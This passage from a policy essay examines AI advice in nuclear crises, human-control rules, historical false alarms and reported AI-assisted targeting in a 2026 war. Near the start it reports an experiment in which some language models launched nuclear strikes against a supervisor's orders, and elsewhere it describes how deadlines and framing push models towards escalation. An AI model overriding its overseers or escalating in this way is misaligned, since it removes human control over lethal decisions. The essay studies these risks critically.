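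Newer models do not reliably avoid escalation either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 models newer than those in Rivera's game. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

Armed forces want models mainly as advisers, but there is no good evidence that calling a model an adviser makes it careful. None of the studies discussed here changed the role and kept everything else the same. One comparison suggests that models are more careful as advisers than as leaders. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI, found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o significantly less inclined to recommend escalation than several other models.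 In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) made models the leader of a major power and asked how willing they were to invade, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 2, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39, the highest of the five models tested. However, the scenarios differed as well as the role, and Touchent's advisers launched more readily than most of Payne's leaders.

Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models might lean towards escalation because they learn from published writing. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. It could explain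 why Payne's models never conceded anything, but not why GPT-5.2 was so restrained until it had a deadline.

### What a leader would need to ask

In the border dispute, imagine that two staff officers consult the same model about the column of missile launchers. One writes that the nation's survival is at stake and that the government must decide by midnight, then lists three kinds of strike and one diplomatic protest. The other describes the same column, sets no deadline, and asks the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it answers. The experiments suggest that the first officer is more likely to get a recommendation to strike. Neither officer has lied or misused the software, and the prime minister may read only what "the AI recommends."

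A prime minister who understood this would ask to see the prompt as well as the answer, and would want to know which options the staff listed, which model and version they used, and whether the advice changed when someone reworded the prompt. If it did, the model's arguments might still be worth reading, but its conclusion should count for little.

Staff should also ask the model more than once, and five times may not be enough. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will recommend it. But a general who has already decided on the threat would have a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five runs, and could then show the president only that answer. A record of every run would make this harder to hide.

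Consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the 2026 benchmark's escalation questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The model's advice also depends on estimates that the staff supply. Chupilkin varied seven facts in each scenario, including the odds of victory, public support and expected deaths, and had GPT-4o-mini judge every combination 100 times. Raising the chance of a quick victory from at most 30% to at least 70% added 23 points to its willingness to invade, and strong public support added 26. Among the costs that had a clear effect, high civilian deaths had the smallest. If a planning staff is too optimistic about a quick victory, as many have been, the model will treat the staff's estimate as fact and base its recommendation on it, and the leader may then mistake that recommendation for an independent second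 opinion.

### When people play too

Games with human players examine how people behave when their own side or the other side has AI. In a RAND wargame, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, people played out a conflict with forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game was exploratory and was more about machines that act on their own than software that gives advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) described crisis simulations in which people faced a nuclear-armed rival with AI, and did not find that the rival's AI necessarily made them escalate. The two results are compatible, because a fast machine can cause an incident that a rival's well-informed staff would not.

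*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared a human team with an AI in December 2024, when each played the US National Security Council in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The people kept raising the stakes and signalling that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The early experiments would have suggested the opposite. The AI also kept essentially the same priorities throughout, while the people shifted their attention from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns. The AI's caution may therefore have been partly a failure to adapt, though a single game isn't enough to tell.

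Human players are an imperfect standard for judging AI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, games give players a strong bias towards action that does not match reality. People who have set aside a day for a war game may be reluctant to spend it waiting. If so, an AI that is less aggressive than the human team may still be more aggressive than a real government.

Real crises provide a rough check on the most alarming results. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, and Payne considers two explanations. Leaders may feel a horror of nuclear war that language models lack, or the world may have been lucky. Luck could plausibly hide a moderate rate of nuclear use, but not one near the 95% in Payne's games. By the same reasoning as for tests without a failure, 20 serious crises with no nuclear use would be compatible with a rate of up to 14%. Payne's games are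 evidence about three language models under particular rules, and Panda and Reddie are right that we can learn little from them about how human leaders would behave.

These experiments also don't show what a human leader would do with a model's advice. Most of them let the models decide or recorded their recommendations without giving them to anyone. The experiments on officers found that people often reject AI advice, and a president might dismiss a recommendation to strike or be swayed by it. Researchers could find out by giving the same crisis to several hundred officers and officials. A third would receive no AI advice, a third would receive advice from a model prompted to look for ways to de-escalate, and a third from the same model working to a deadline. Comparing the groups' decisions would show how much the advice had changed them, and in which direction.

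## Whether requiring a human decision is enough

The accepted safeguard is that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, whatever an AI advises. Four nuclear powers have put some version of this rule in writing. It would keep a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself. But a decision is still human when a president believes a false warning or a commander misreads a screen, and the rules on nuclear weapons do not address what the person deciding has to know.

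### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a commitment in mid-2021, Defense Department officials found it weird and asked why anyone would let AI decide. Britain and France made similar commitments later in 2022.

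China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement". The sentence did not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

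These four states do not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but neither the United States nor Russia supported it, and such resolutions do not bind governments.

The 2022 American policy covers actions that inform a president's decision, which would include analysing a missile warning. The Biden–Xi commitment made in Lima covers only the decision, so a president who ordered retaliation because software wrongly reported an attack would still have kept it. The American policy would also put a person somewhere in the warning chain, but that person could pass on the false report in good faith.

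Requiring "a human decision" can mean several things. Vaddi described a possible future in which a president approves one attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the individual targets. McGuire insisted that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but thought AI would probably make many of the later ones. According to Vaddi, Congress has called for "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions. This is stricter, because it suggests that commanders below the president would have to act too.

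Vaddi also admitted that, despite having held that job, he could not keep up with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can and cannot do for nuclear policy. He said this was largely true of many people who now work on AI in that field. An official can negotiate a promise of human control without such knowledge, because the promise requires a person to make the decision but does not require that person to understand AI.

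### Which rules require understanding

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The omission matters because a president chooses among options that planners have prepared. If AI selected the targets for one option, it might include the headquarters from which the enemy could call off its own attack. The president might approve that option without knowing that the headquarters was a target, and a human would still have made the decision to launch.

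The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would require more than a human's presence. Operators and commanders would need training to understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions. However, the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so lawyers could dispute whether the training requirement covers software that only recommends targets. Each approval would last three years and extend to substantially similar systems, while the Pentagon said in its January strategy that it wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. The bill provides for new tests after a system changes, but leaves much of this to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon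 has proposed cutting the budget of the director's office by two-thirds.

A related bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), makes understanding part of the definition of control. Under the bill, commanders have ultimate responsibility for a weapon only if they can exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the weapon's operational context through training. The committee borrowed substantial parts of this bill too. But the committee's rules will have no force unless the final annual defence act includes them, and the defence bill was still before Congress on 8 December 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

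The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and training in a weapon's limits. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person can exercise this judgment without manual control, by assessing the situation and releasing a weapon that then operates by itself. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the usual reviews when there is an urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days. The directive covers weapons, so software that shows a person a list of targets falls largely outside it.

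In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. He also ordered a curriculum to teach "relevant personnel" about the capabilities and limitations of the newest AI, but this group may not include the leaders who approve its use.

The same memorandum cancelled Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from removing the human from the loop in actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Earlier in 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson had said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The cancellation therefore probably does not mean the government plans to automate launches, but it shows how easily one administration can withdraw another's written safeguard.

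Internationally, the Political Declaration on military AI comes closest to requiring understanding, because states that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits. The first version, which the United States issued in February 2023, also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed from that November left this out.

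| Rule | What people must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Stay in the loop for actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | A president can change it |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| Senate committee's nuclear ban, 2026 | Make the decision to launch or detonate | None unless Congress enacts it |
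| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise judgement over the use of force, and learn the weapon's limits | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive its reviews |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Learn the limits of the military AI they use or approve | Not binding |

The nuclear rules in the table require only that a human be present. The rules that require understanding cover autonomous weapons or military AI in general, and none of them clearly applies to a president.

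### Two false alarms that people caught

People made the final decision in four well-known incidents involving automated warning or weapons systems. None of those systems used machine learning, but their operators, like people using AI, had to decide whether to believe a machine.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed many Soviet missiles on their way. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw the same picture, which was convincing because it was a simulation of an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that test data had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. Officers checked directly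 with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this alarm and two more that a faulty computer chip caused in June 1980. They concluded that the machines had failed but the people had judged the warnings correctly. The staff evaluated about 150 false alarms in the 18 months to June 1980. None led to a disastrous response, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% per alarm, or two disasters a year at about 100 alarms a year. This period alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the decades without a mistaken launch are much better evidence.

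On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether to believe it. Soviet ground radars could not have detected any missiles yet, so the lack of radar detections was little help. Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

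Petrov later gave two main reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, not five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was unfinished. He was an engineer who had helped write the instructions for duty officers, so he understood the system unusually well. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave years afterwards. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, has questioned the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, because other people and sensors stood between his report and a launch.

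Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sound. Suppose an officer thinks a warning is as likely to be real as false, and that a false alarm is 50 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles. If the warning shows five, the officer's estimate of the chance of a real attack should fall from 50% to about 2%. But the same reasoning would have misled NORAD officers in 1979, when their screens showed just the kind of attack they expected. They needed a second source to find the mistake. An AI warning system trained on simulated attacks might fail in the same way, because its false alarms could resemble the attacks planners had imagined.

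### Three aircraft that people shot down

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew engage them. Accounts of what Aegis showed vary because the Pentagon's first account was wrong. That day, Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship at high speed and was outside the commercial air corridor.

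Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside the corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but several crew members had reported or remembered a descending aircraft with a military code. Fogarty's team thought stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived, a process it called "scenario fulfillment". The team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

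The system "worked as designed", but the design made it hard to tell what the aircraft was and what it was doing. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare readings on a small screen over time to learn whether the aircraft was climbing. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, because an operator had left the receiver set to that range. Later analysts have suggested that the crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft, because the system had changed the airliner's track number.

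Captain Will Rogers of the USS *Vincennes* had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Someone in the control room suggested it might be commercial, but others kept reporting an attack. Waiting also seemed dangerous, because in May 1987 Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, which had not defended itself in time. Commander David Carlson, on a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had doubted the decision to fire but had not pressed the *Vincennes* to check again.

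This case counts against the view that human control is enough. A trained officer made the decision while the ship had accurate information aboard, but the crew's account of it was less reliable than the machine's. Advocates of military AI can fairly cite the case as a reason to give software more influence over what commanders believe.

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading towards them and fired, killing both airmen.

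The British Board of Inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery also lacked its normal communications with headquarters, where officers had a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

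In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more control. The batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in the region, so the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. As with the false missile warnings, even a very low error rate could produce several deadly mistakes because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles. A crew member who understood this would have had a reason to doubt the screen, but the training encouraged crews to trust it.

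### Targeting in the 2026 war against Iran

US forces used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran, but what its language model contributed is less clear. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) states that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict autonomous weapons, says only that reporting has indicated this. Both cite the same *Washington Post* article of 4 March, so they count as one source on Claude's role.

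"Helped generate" is also vague. An analyst might ask Claude to summarise the intelligence on a building that a colleague had already chosen, or Claude might suggest the building in the first place. People would need different checks for each. The clearest public account of an AI error during the war is of the false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, and people were involved at every stage of that case too.

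Early in the war, a deadly strike attributed to US forces hit a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. On 11 March a group of senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the school and other civilian casualties. Later that month, *Military Times* described the strike as casting a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The letter and the coverage show that people suspected AI might have played a part, but do not establish that it selected the school. Americans for Responsible Innovation refers more broadly to documented targeting errors in the campaign, which AI may or may not have caused.

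A school can end up on a target list because a model mislabels the building, a database still lists its former use, or an analyst enters the wrong coordinates. A human could approve the strike in any of these cases, so knowing that somebody approved it would not reveal what went wrong. Investigators would need to know what the software displayed, when anyone had last checked the building, and how long the reviewers had to decide. The Senate committee's draft would require weapon systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would help investigators if the requirement also covered software like Maven.

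At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure manual control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is plausible, but it concerns how people use these systems and does not establish what happened at Minab. Pentagon policy does not guarantee manual control, so officers could follow Directive 3000.09 exactly without resolving the witnesses' concern.

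The pace of targeting gives some reason for that concern. At the Army's hoped-for pace of a thousand targets an hour, each person in a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision, barely more than the Patriot crew had. If somebody instead spent ten minutes comparing each target with recent images and a list of protected sites, that pace would require about 167 people working without a break. Some decisions would be easy, and many would not lead to a strike. But a commander who adopts that pace with only 20 people has in effect decided that most targets will get a cursory check.

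Confirming that a target is genuine is also not enough. Summers explains that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. In the border dispute, the software might identify the missile launchers correctly and the lawyer might approve the strike. Only the policy adviser would raise the danger that the neighbour would see the strike as an attack on its nuclear forces. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must remain human. They would also need to agree how much time those judgements take, because 72 seconds is too short to consider whether a neighbour will fear for its nuclear forces.

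### When human judgement worked

Having more time helped, but some people with several minutes still made fatal mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress guarantee humans at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages a target, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. That might prevent reflexive approvals. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds. NORAD's officers needed about six minutes, which they used to contact people with direct access to the sensors.

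Those minutes were useful because independent information was available. The Patriot crew had lost its normal link to the wider air picture, while the *Vincennes* had accurate data that did not reach the captain in a usable form. AI could weaken this safeguard even if no human were removed from the decision process. If one model processed both the satellite and the radar data, a president's staff could call two stations and hear the same mistake from both. Armed forces that use AI in warning systems therefore need to ensure that people can still examine the original sensor data and know how to interpret it.

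Petrov could not get a second source in time, so he relied on what he knew about the system and about how an enemy would attack. His case is the best evidence that understanding a machine can compensate for missing data. A president is unlikely to have an engineer's knowledge, but an adviser could supply it if the adviser is on the call and the president knows to ask.

People also need to feel free to doubt the system. NORAD's staff routinely evaluated false alarms, so questioning another one was part of their job. But Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and captains had learned from the attack on the *Stark* that hesitation could kill their sailors. Petrov had less freedom to doubt than his fame suggests, since by his own account his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. A law can require a human in the loop, but training and careers largely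 determine whether that person feels able to object. For example, officers have a reason not to object if headquarters judges them by how many targets they approve.

Four cases can't show which condition matters most. The Patriot crew had little time, poor information and training that discouraged doubt, so nobody can tell which of these, if corrected, would have saved the Tornado. The nuclear cases are also a biased sample. If somebody had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might have been no inquiry. Machine learning adds another difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that engineers could trace why the older, rule-based systems had failed, but that nobody may be able to explain why a trained model reported a missile that was not there.

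Vaddi offers a fair reply to worries about relying on another Petrov. Nuclear states have spent decades building procedures so that safety doesn't depend on one person refusing to turn a key. The same approach could protect a president who misunderstands AI. Before a crisis, a government could require that any warning of attack come from two sources that share no software, and that the officer who briefs the president state how often each has been wrong. It could also name an official with authority to stop the process when the sources disagree.

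Such requirements take time, and a leader who plans to launch before enemy missiles land may not have enough. If a country's forces can survive an attack, its leader can wait for better evidence, or even for the first explosion. Protecting its submarines and missiles years before a crisis may do more to prevent a mistaken launch than any rule about AI.
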